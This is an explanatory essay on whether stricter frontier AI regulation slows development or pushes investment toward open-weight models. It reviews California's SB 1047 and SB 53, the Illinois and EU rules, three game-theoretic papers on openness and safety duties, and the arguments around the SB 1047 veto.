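# Whether Stricter Regulation of Frontier AI Models Slows Development or Moves Investment to Open Models

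## How regulation could change the pace of AI and the direction of investment

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and government orders that place duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted one such law in September 2025 and Illinois another in July 2026, and the European Union's AI Act also has provisions for these models. The usual aim is to prevent catastrophic accidents and misuse. The duties might also slow the companies down, and might push customers and investors towards models that anyone can download, though both effects are disputed. Governments find downloadable models harder to control, and some of the laws partly exempt them.

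### Four kinds of model and who pays for them

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) quotes a common definition of frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Regulators need something easier to count, so California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's.

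A closed model is one that customers can use only through its developer's service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading closed models and charge for access. The developer keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, on servers it controls. This lets it watch for misuse or cut off a customer, and prevents rivals from selling the same model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone with the right hardware can run and modify it. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the exclusive right to sell the model. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks can host it, and according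 to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. That leaves little margin for the company that paid for the training.

Open developers therefore tend to look for their return elsewhere. According to *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), Meta released its Llama models partly so that outside programmers would build on its technology, partly to recruit researchers, and partly to turn the model into a cheap commodity, which hurts competitors that charge for theirs. Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, is a major backer of Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer. Some companies build both open and closed models. OpenAI released an open model, GPT-OSS, two days before GPT-5, its stronger closed model. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Precaution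 Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), describes this pattern as open source behind the frontier and closed source at it.

"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though many people use it for any open-weight model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. It also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. DeepSeek keeps its training data closed, so it would not qualify. The difference matters legally wherever a statute exempts "open-source" models.

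### From disclosure to prohibition

The lightest rules require disclosure. Under SB 53, any frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. No one has to approve the report. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and face civil penalties if they depart from it.

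Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, while California and New York require none. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines compliance with the law and the company's internal controls. The audits follow a yearly schedule and do not delay any particular model.

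Pre-release review delays a model's release because a government or outside body must test it first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared frontier models to airplanes, and Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* quotes his view that releases "should be blocked or reversed" when models fall short of high safety standards. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes most restrictions but would accept a milder version, in which developers must obtain outside evaluations before release and share the findings but make the final decision themselves.

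Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before they build or release a model. Prohibition is the strictest option. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would pause advanced AI development.

Regulation becomes much more restrictive when it moves from audits to reviews that can block a release. Requirements up to and including audits take a developer's money and staff time, but a review that can block a release also gives the government control over when the model comes out.

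### Five channels

The most familiar way regulation could slow AI development is by adding compliance costs. Money a developer spends on lawyers, evaluators, auditors and documentation cannot go into training. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also includes the opportunity cost, which is what the same resources would have earned in their best alternative use. Much of the compliance cost is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. In a hypothetical example, a requirement that costs $10 million a year would use 1% of a $1 billion development budget and all of a $10 million one.

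Published estimates are much lower, but they also show compliance taking a smaller share of investment as models get larger. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It assumed five extra staff for at least three months, an external evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. These components add up to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶. Because investment in the model rises from €61 million to €2 billion over that range, the share spent on compliance falls from 1.34% to 0.07%. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, called its calculations back-of-the-envelope, and left out the cost of delays and lawsuits. Even so, compliance would have to cost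 more than ten times these estimates to be a significant burden on a frontier developer.

Growing budgets further reduce the burden of compliance. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If budgets kept growing at that rate, a duty with a fixed cost equal to 1% of the budget this year would take less than 0.2% in two years. Fixed compliance costs therefore favour large developers over small ones. They put open developers at a disadvantage to closed ones only when the open developer is smaller, as with a university group but not Meta or Alibaba. Companies that modify someone else's model are the most exposed. If the duties apply to them, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns, they may stay out of the market, leave it, or not comply.

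Delay works differently because developers cannot always spend money to shorten it. AI agents may soon do much of the testing and paperwork, but *Automated Compliance* points out that they cannot shorten a wait fixed in calendar time. Whether such a wait favours open or closed developers depends on what it delays. The paper's example is a six-month "adaptation buffer" during which a developer may not distribute the weights of its most advanced models. That rule would bind open developers but leave closed ones free to sell access. A review that covered only models above a high compute threshold would tend to favour open developers instead. The best closed model would have to wait while a somewhat weaker open one remained available, and the closed developer would lose part of a lead that is already only months long.

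Uncertainty about future access to models affects customers before developers. A business that builds a product on a closed model has to rebuild if the model disappears. If it thinks that is likely enough, it will spend money in advance on protection, perhaps by keeping a second model ready. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that developers felt burned after building on Anthropic's Fable 5 and losing access shortly after its release, and that their interest in open models was growing. This uncertainty favours open developers because a downloaded copy of a model keeps working. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that a developer loses control of weights once they are public. But the protection covers only the copy a customer already has. American companies release open models irregularly, according to the Manhattan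 Institute, so customers cannot count on a successor. A government can also forbid businesses to use a model, even though it cannot delete their copies.

Liability law can affect open and closed developers differently when someone strips a model's safeguards, does harm with it, and the victims sue the original developer. A closed developer can filter requests and suspend accounts. An open developer cannot patch or recall copies already released, so if the law makes it liable for them, it can hardly reduce its risk except by not publishing. American Action Forum's *Open-Source AI* made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. Strict liability for downstream use favours closed developers, but ordinary American tort law may favour open ones. Nobel and colleagues note that open licences disclaim warranties, and that a developer who has given up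 control can argue that it did not cause the harm. They conclude that open release may carry the least legal risk even though it is the hardest kind to reverse.

Exemptions give developers a reason to qualify for lighter rules. Some exemptions depend on openness. The European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the explanatory text of the AI Act, excuses open-source models from certain transparency duties unless they present a systemic risk. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a model doesn't qualify as open-source if its licence bans commercial use or requires an extra licence above some number of users. Other exemptions depend on size, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses headcount, revenue and the cost of computing as possible tests. Which test suits depends on which developers the legislature wants to exempt. Exemptions favour open developers as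 long as their models remain below the threshold for stricter rules. The AI Frontiers commentary calls this threshold a "regulatory cliff" because an open developer that improves its model enough to cross it can face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply.

### Rival predictions

Some opponents and some supporters of strict regulation predict that it would slow frontier development. Opponents object to the slowdown. OpenAI has argued that even modest requirements could harm national security by slowing progress, and that development would move to countries with little oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the claim. Others want the slowdown. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, calls for a legal halt to frontier development. danielms thinks the halt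 need not cover open models, which in this view are too weak to start improving themselves. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, would slow the frontier by requiring every model that a company offers to the public to be open-weight. Companies could then no longer sell exclusive access to their models, and would lose much of the income that pays for the next training run.

It is plausible that prohibition, long delays or a law like Gold's would slow AI development, but much less plausible that compliance costs alone would. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that compliance will cost a small fraction of what development does, which is consistent with The Future Society's calculations.

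A second camp predicts that strict rules send users and money to open models. Palazzolo's reporting supports this, as does PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*, which found that limits on access to the most advanced American models were speeding up business interest in open alternatives, including Chinese ones. Both mostly describe interest rather than completed moves, and some customers may be switching to save money, which they might have done under any law. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that by experimenting with GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, the company had kept its AI spending flat while its usage rose.

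The AI Frontiers commentary, the American Action Forum and Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, make the opposite forecast, that strict rules would hurt open models first. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a regulator who demands a safe model can approve only a restricted service built on top of one. Open release would then become impossible, newcomers would need permission to catch up, and power would concentrate in the few companies that hold full models. Howard favors regulating risky uses rather than development.

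This camp also questions the labs' motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. When Nvidia organised an industry letter defending open weights in July 2026, OpenAI and Google signed days late, leaving Anthropic as the major lab that had not signed. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. Both the labs and Nvidia have commercial interests, which are a reason to check their arguments about risk but do not refute them.

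These last two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of rules. An order that cuts off access to a closed service gives customers a reason to download open models, while developers have a reason not to publish a model's weights if the model itself is subject to a licence or liability rule. If a government did both, demand for open models would rise while the supply of new ones fell.

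Some hold that current rules are too light to change the pace of AI or the direction of investment. The legislature's findings in California's SB 53 state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory. Brookings describes the California approach as structured transparency that does not freeze the technology. In Europe, Brundage's *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* judged even the most intensive requirements of that draft mostly feasible for big companies. If this view is right, steady progress under the current laws is weak evidence about what licensing would do.

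### Development, release, usage and investment

"Slowing AI" can refer to development, meaning how fast companies build more capable models, or to release, meaning when the public gets them. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it deals separately with models that a company uses only internally, for which large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. A review that delays a launch by three months does not stop the developer from training the next model or using the unreleased one in its own research. Launch dates are therefore poor evidence of whether a rule has slowed development, especially since the work behind an on-time launch may predate the rule. A delayed release can still slow development by reducing revenue, because a company that cannot sell a finished model has less to spend on its successor, but that effect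 would take time to appear.

"Moving to open models" can mean a shift in usage or in investment, and usage can shift without investment. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, even as the technology industry was warming to open models. The size of a shift in usage also depends on whether it is measured in text or in money. In a hypothetical case where open models process half of all the text on a platform at a tenth of the closed models' price, they have 50% of the tokens but only about 9% of the spending. Most of that 9% goes to the companies that host the models and to their chip suppliers, and the developer that trained the model may receive none of it. Investors look at expected profit, so heavy use of a free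 model could even persuade them that there is little to earn by building another.

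## What economic models predict when the law rewards or penalises openness

Three recent papers use game theory to work out how AI companies would respond to rules on openness or safety. In each paper, one company, the developer, builds a general-purpose model, and another, the adapter, customises it for a particular use. Each company does whatever pays it best, given what it expects the other to do next. Economists solve such games by working backwards from the last move, and they call the resulting set of choices an equilibrium. The quantities in these games have no units, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

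### When a penalty opens a model

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, start from the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models, a term that regulators define in different ways. They put openness on a scale, ω, from just above 0 for a closed model to 1 for a model published in full without restrictions. The game runs in this order:

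1. The regulator announces a threshold θ, the openness at which a model counts as open, and a penalty p for models below it. The penalty represents the cost of duties from which open models are exempt.
2. The developer and the adapter bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer, which has already trained a model with performance α₀, chooses ω.
4. The adapter improves the model to performance α₁. Revenue equals α₁.

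The payoffs are:

Developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − hα₁(1 − ω) − p, with p due only if ω < θ

Adapter: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − hα₁ω

As the developer opens its model, it gives up part of its share δ and gains a reputational benefit, ε, instead. It also pays α₀ω to document and release the model, plus hosting costs at a rate h. The adapter keeps the rest of the revenue. Openness makes improving the model cheaper for the adapter, but leaves it with more of the hosting bill. Its most profitable choice is

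α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − hω]/2

so it hardly improves a closed model at all.

One of the paper's examples has a weak model, with α₀ = 0.1, h = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Without regulation, the developer takes 53% of the revenue and keeps the model closed, and each company earns about 0.048. The regulator then sets the threshold at 0.6 and the penalty at 0.05, and the companies agree on a new split that gives the developer 97%. If the developer opens the model to 0.6, the adapter improves it to

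α₁ = 0.1 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6)/2 = 0.2746

and the developer earns

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.4) × 0.2746 − 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.2746 × 0.4 = 0.0575

If the developer stays closed, it earns only 0.97 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.042, so it opens the model. The adapter earns 0.109, and both companies do better than they did without regulation. A promise to open the model would not have been enough to achieve this, because without the penalty a developer with a 97% share would earn 0.092 by staying closed and leave the adapter with almost nothing.

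At that 97% share, the developer opens its model once the penalty passes about 0.0345, the difference between 0.092 and 0.0575. A smaller penalty only lowers its profit. Raising the penalty further has no effect, because a developer that has opened its model does not pay it. Qiu and colleagues' general formula for the switching point, p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − h)α₁, assumes that the model ends up equally good whether open or closed. Here it gives about 0.195, although the developer in their example opens at 0.05.

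It is much harder to make a developer open a strong model. If α₀ is 1 and everything else stays the same, the developer earns 0.92 before any penalty by staying closed, but would lose money by opening to 0.6, however the two companies split the revenue. The developer therefore pays the penalty, or withdraws the model from the market if the penalty exceeds 0.92. A regulator would do better to lower the threshold. At 0.2, a penalty of about 0.35 is enough to make the developer open to that level.

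The withdrawal depends on the assumption that release costs grow in proportion to performance. This is plausible if the developer must do extensive safety work before an irreversible release, but much less plausible if it only has to upload files. Without release costs, a penalty of about 0.42 would lead the developer to open the strong model even at the 0.6 threshold.

The general prediction is that an exemption leads developers to release weaker models openly but keep the strongest closed. Qiu and colleagues compare this with actual releases and find that closed models have tended to score higher than open ones of the same generation. The comparison is loose, partly because their data list Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 as closed, although both have downloadable weights.

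The result has limited bearing on whether investment moves to open models, because the game has only one developer. That developer can change how it releases its model, but customers cannot leave a closed company for an open one. The game also cannot show a slowdown, because the developer finishes training before the regulator announces anything.

### The openness trap

Publishing a model can also help a competitor. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) adds that competitor to the analysis. In period one, only an incumbent developer sells access to a model. In period two, an entrant offers another model, and the adapter chooses between them.

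The incumbent begins by choosing a fee per unit of use, w, which can be high or low, and an openness level, η. The adapter earns R per unit of use (θ in the paper) and chooses an effort Q, which also determines how much people use its product. Its costs are:

Period one: cQ₁²/(1 + η₁)

Period two, staying with the incumbent: cQ₂²/[(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

Period two, switching to the entrant: cQ₂²/[(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂′)]

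Here c scales the cost of adaptation, the subscripts mark the period, and η₂′ is the entrant's openness. The parameter k measures learning, or how much an adapter's past work with the incumbent's model lowers the cost of adapting that model again. An adapter that switches loses this saving but can still use the tools and documentation that the incumbent published in period one, so η₁ lowers the cost of adapting the entrant's model. In period two both developers charge the low fee and open fully, so the adapter stays if kQ₁ is at least as large as η₁.

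In period one the adapter's best effort is Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(R − w₁)/2c. A low fee therefore increases use and builds loyalty. Openness also increases use, but it helps the entrant even more. Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent picks one of three strategies, depending on k. The table applies their formulas to one of their illustrations, with R = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

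| Strategy | Learning, k | Fee in period one | Openness in period one | Model used in period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | entrant's |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | incumbent's |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | incumbent's |

When learning is weak, keeping the adapter costs more than it is worth, so the incumbent opens fully and charges what it can before the adapter leaves. When learning is somewhat stronger, the incumbent restricts openness to keep the adapter. When it is stronger still, the incumbent can be fairly open again, because a low fee has made the adapter very experienced with the incumbent's model.

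Suppose a law requires full openness and k is 0.26. Without the law, the incumbent would charge 0.5 and choose an openness of 1.41. The law raises openness only to 1.5, but that is enough to make the adapter leave for the entrant in period two. The incumbent no longer gains from building loyalty, so it raises its fee to 2.5. The adapter's effort in period one falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Its effort in period two rises slightly, from 13.55 to 14.06, because the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt. Total welfare, meaning all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap.

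The trap is narrow in this illustration, where the law lowers welfare only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. The law makes no difference under Harvest and raises welfare everywhere else. The trap disappears if a little of the adapter's experience carries over to the entrant's model. A transfer coefficient of 0.005 is enough, compared with 0.26 for the incumbent's own model. In a similar illustration with a high fee of 2.25, an extra running cost equal to 5% of the adapter's revenue per unit of use turns the welfare loss at k = 0.26 into a gain.

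A more serious problem is that Xu and colleagues assume the adapter always buys access from the model's developer. They leave out adapters that run the model themselves and cloud companies that host it. If a law forced the incumbent to publish its weights, those hosts could undercut the fee of 2.5, and the incumbent might not be able to raise it. The trap therefore applies better to a law requiring developers to publish documentation and tools than to one requiring them to publish weights. It also applies less well to transparency laws such as SB 53, since a safety report may not help anyone adapt a rival's model.

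The example does show money moving between developers. At k = 0.26, the law cuts the incumbent's profit from 9.5 to 7.8, while the entrant, which would otherwise have earned nothing, makes 7.0. But the entrant is no more open than the incumbent in period two, so the money does not move from closed models to open ones. The adapter's work on applications slows in period one. Xu and colleagues hold the capability of the underlying models fixed, so the trap cannot show whether frontier development slows.

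### Duties on the developer or the adapter

Howard's proposal to regulate risky uses of AI and leave development alone would put the duties on adapters. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could make products less safe. In the simplest version of their game, the developer brings a model to safety level β₀ and the adapter raises it to β₁. The regulator can set a minimum for either or both. The payoffs are:

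Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

δ is again the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ scale the two companies' costs. The table shows the equations' results when r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's β₀ | Final safety β₁ | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
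|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the adapter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety level of 0.4 for the adapter can backfire when the unregulated product already reaches 0.5. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety and leaves the adapter to pay for all of it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect. A minimum at or above that level cannot backfire, so their result counts only against weak rules on uses.

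Safety duties on both the developer and the adapter can leave both companies better off. Each gains if the other invests more in safety, but without a law the adapter would cut back once the developer had invested. A law binds both of them, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. A duty on the developer alone also raises safety, but in this example it costs the developer a third of its profit, while the adapter benefits.

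Two assumptions limit how far the result applies to open models. The first is that the developer receives a share of the adapter's revenue, but a developer that gives its weights away may receive none. The second is that customers pay more for safer products. That seems reasonable for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but less so for protection against catastrophic misuse, where most of the victims would not be customers. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would invest in it without a law, so a weak rule could not reduce safety.

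Of the three papers, this one comes closest to the question of whether regulation slows development, because in a fuller version the developer chooses performance as well as safety. If the safety minimum θ_G binds and the developer still invests in performance, it chooses

performance = δr_α/(2c_α) − (x/c_α)θ_G

where r_α is the revenue per unit of performance, c_α scales the cost of performance, and x measures how far work on safety makes work on performance more expensive. If x is positive, a stricter minimum lowers performance. If x is zero it has no effect, and if x is negative, because the two kinds of work help each other, stricter rules go with better models. So the answer turns on x, and Laufer and colleagues try a range of values without measuring it.

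### Missing rivals, investors and time

None of the three papers estimates its model on data, so their numbers show that an outcome is possible under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, do estimate a model of why companies choose openness, using data from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. According to their preliminary estimates, the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that companies open their models mainly for later gains, because outside developers' work helps improve the next generation of models. They infer those gains from the companies' choices, assuming the companies chose sensibly.

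If Jamison and Yu are right, Qiu and colleagues leave out the main reason for openness, because the developer in their economic model gets only an immediate reputational benefit. Companies that open one generation of models for the sake of the next might respond less to a penalty or an exemption than the example suggests. Jamison and Yu also cite an empirical study by Habibi (2025) which found, consistent with the theory, that the incentive to release open models may weaken as quality approaches the frontier.

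All the developers in the three papers are within the regulator's reach, but the fear that strict rules will send customers abroad is largely about Chinese open-weight models. The entrant in Xu and colleagues' game could be a foreign company, but in the main version it enters regardless of the law, with an equally capable model and a fixed fee. In an extension where entry is costly and the entrant chooses whether to enter, an openness requirement can raise welfare by bringing in a competitor that the incumbent would have kept out.

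These games also leave out outside investors, so no player decides whether to fund the next AI model. The companies' payoffs are only a hint of where investors might put their money. The developer in Qiu and colleagues' game that pays a penalty and carries on might, in reality, find it harder to raise capital.

These economic models also leave out the race between developers. Qiu and colleagues and Laufer and colleagues each describe a single sequence of moves, and the underlying AI models do not improve over the two periods of Xu and colleagues' game. A review that delayed a release by six months would not hurt the developer in any of them, because no rival could use the time to catch up, whether through its own research or by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

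Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that racing gives a company a reason to release too early if it would profit from being first but would not pay for the harm it caused. Strict liability removes that reason, but it can also discourage useful research, because the company bears much of the risk while others share the benefit. They also stress that rules change which technologies companies pursue, and that a regulator may not know which line of research will turn out safer. The three models measure performance on a single scale or hold it fixed, so they cannot represent a developer that responds to a rule by building a different kind of AI.

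## California's frontier AI bills and the state laws that followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a strict bill that would have held developers responsible for catastrophic uses of their models, including versions that other people had modified. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted lighter laws, so the existing evidence is about light rules, and the effects of strict ones are still debated.

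### SB 1047 as passed

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million of computing power. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

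Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, publish a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and of every copy it controlled. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or from an AI's own criminal conduct, or something comparably grave. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and, from 2026, to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year.

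One provision went well beyond planning and testing by barring developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers judged this risk themselves and did not need official approval for a release, but the state attorney general could sue afterwards. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. A first violation could therefore cost $10 million for the cheapest covered model and $100 million for one that took $1 billion to train.

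Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below the threshold at which responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. The original developer could therefore be liable for harm done with someone else's version of its model, but only if the developer's own model had contributed materially to the harm.

The definition of a derivative also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap removal of safeguards that worried both sides. The June version had no such condition. A court might have read the definition more broadly, because the final bill still required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

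### How the amendments answered open-source critics

SB 1047 changed considerably between the spring and August of 2024, and its best-known critics were writing about different drafts. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes IBM and Meta, attacked an early draft in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Its main complaint was that developers would have to be able to shut down every derivative of a model, although nobody can shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The group also objected to the draft's exemption for harmless models. Developers had to claim the exemption before training, and a model did not qualify if outside experts could make it dangerous by fine-tuning it.

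The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for a June hearing, proposed limiting the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control and abolishing the exemption, so that every covered model would need a risk assessment. Another amendment made the bill stricter. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, which would have been a form of pre-release approval. The final bill replaced this with a yearly audit that would not have delayed any release.

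The last big changes came in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which no agency could lower, and removed the proposed regulator and the penalty of perjury for false certifications. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that they would prevent it.

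The AI Alliance had asked lawmakers to limit developers' duties to models they controlled. The final bill did this for shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reports, but not for safeguards or the ban on risky releases. It never exempted open-source models.

### Whether open releases would have suffered most

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case that the bill's shutdown duty would harm open models. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might shut down, and that universities would suffer because they rely on open-weight models for teaching and research. But her article appeared in August, after the committee had narrowed the duty. The committee had already told the open-source community to "rest easy", because the models they downloaded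 would not contain a permanent kill switch. Marcus made the same point in his reply to her, *Dear Fei-Fei*. The bill did require cloud companies to be able to shut down a customer's computing, but only if the customer was using enough of it to train a covered model.

Andrew Ng, another prominent computer scientist, worried more about vagueness. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he warned that a jury might decide years later that a developer's precautions had not been "reasonable". Google could pay for lawyers and auditors, but many contributors to open-source projects have no revenue. The August amendments removed two of the things he feared most, prosecution for perjury and a regulator that could extend the rules to small fine-tuning projects, but kept the word "reasonable". Calvin defends it as the usual standard in American injury law, which is true,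 though courts have had little chance to apply it to AI models.

The ban on risky releases is a better reason to think that open developers would have suffered most. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its closed developer could argue in court that filters and account suspensions kept the risk reasonable. An open developer could not rely on safeguards that anyone who downloads the weights can remove, so publishing the same model might be illegal even if selling access to it were legal.

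The committee supported the bill but also had doubts on this point. It noted in its analysis that the original developer would have to guarantee that a model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used up to almost a third of the original computing power, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount, could start to change a model's behaviour. Mark Lemley, interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought that compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments, because they cannot track what others do to their models.

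Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous the models are. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought open models carry real risks of irreversible harm and considered the bill a bare minimum. If Bengio is right about a given model, the law ought to treat publishing it as the riskier act. The ban would not have applied to a harmless model, so its developer could have released it. Problems would have arisen in the cases in between, where a developer could not tell how a court would see the risk and kept the weights private to be safe.

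The bill would have affected few models at first. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no openly available model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have affected small developers mainly through the large companies whose models they build on, for example if Meta had stopped publishing its best models. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill alongside Meta, according to Kohler, although a law that held back open releases would have removed some of their competition. Anthropic gave the bill measured support after lawmakers adopted some of the company's suggestions.

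### The Encina study and the veto

Opponents also predicted that AI companies would leave. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move out of the state. The study appeared on a website of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Encina Advisors did not name a client.

The study is a six-page slide deck with no economic model, survey or interviews. Most of it describes the size of the industry, sometimes misleadingly. It counts 111,259 jobs in an "AI-related industry" that covers nearly all research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences. It also reports the rise in state capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%.

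Only one page discusses the bill's provisions. It relies heavily on an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The interview includes the question of whether researchers' salaries and data costs would count towards the bill's $100 million threshold. These would not have counted, because the bill included only the cost of computing power.

Encina Advisors also suggested that companies might move to other American states, but did not consider whether moving would free them from the law. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the relocation threat a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians. A developer would have had to give up those customers to avoid the law. The study is a useful rough guide to what California would lose if AI companies left, but it gives almost no evidence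 that they would leave.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave other reasons for his veto. He argued that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised it for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions while ignoring whether anyone was using AI in high-risk settings. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but not open-source developers or companies leaving. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and did not object to a state law as such.

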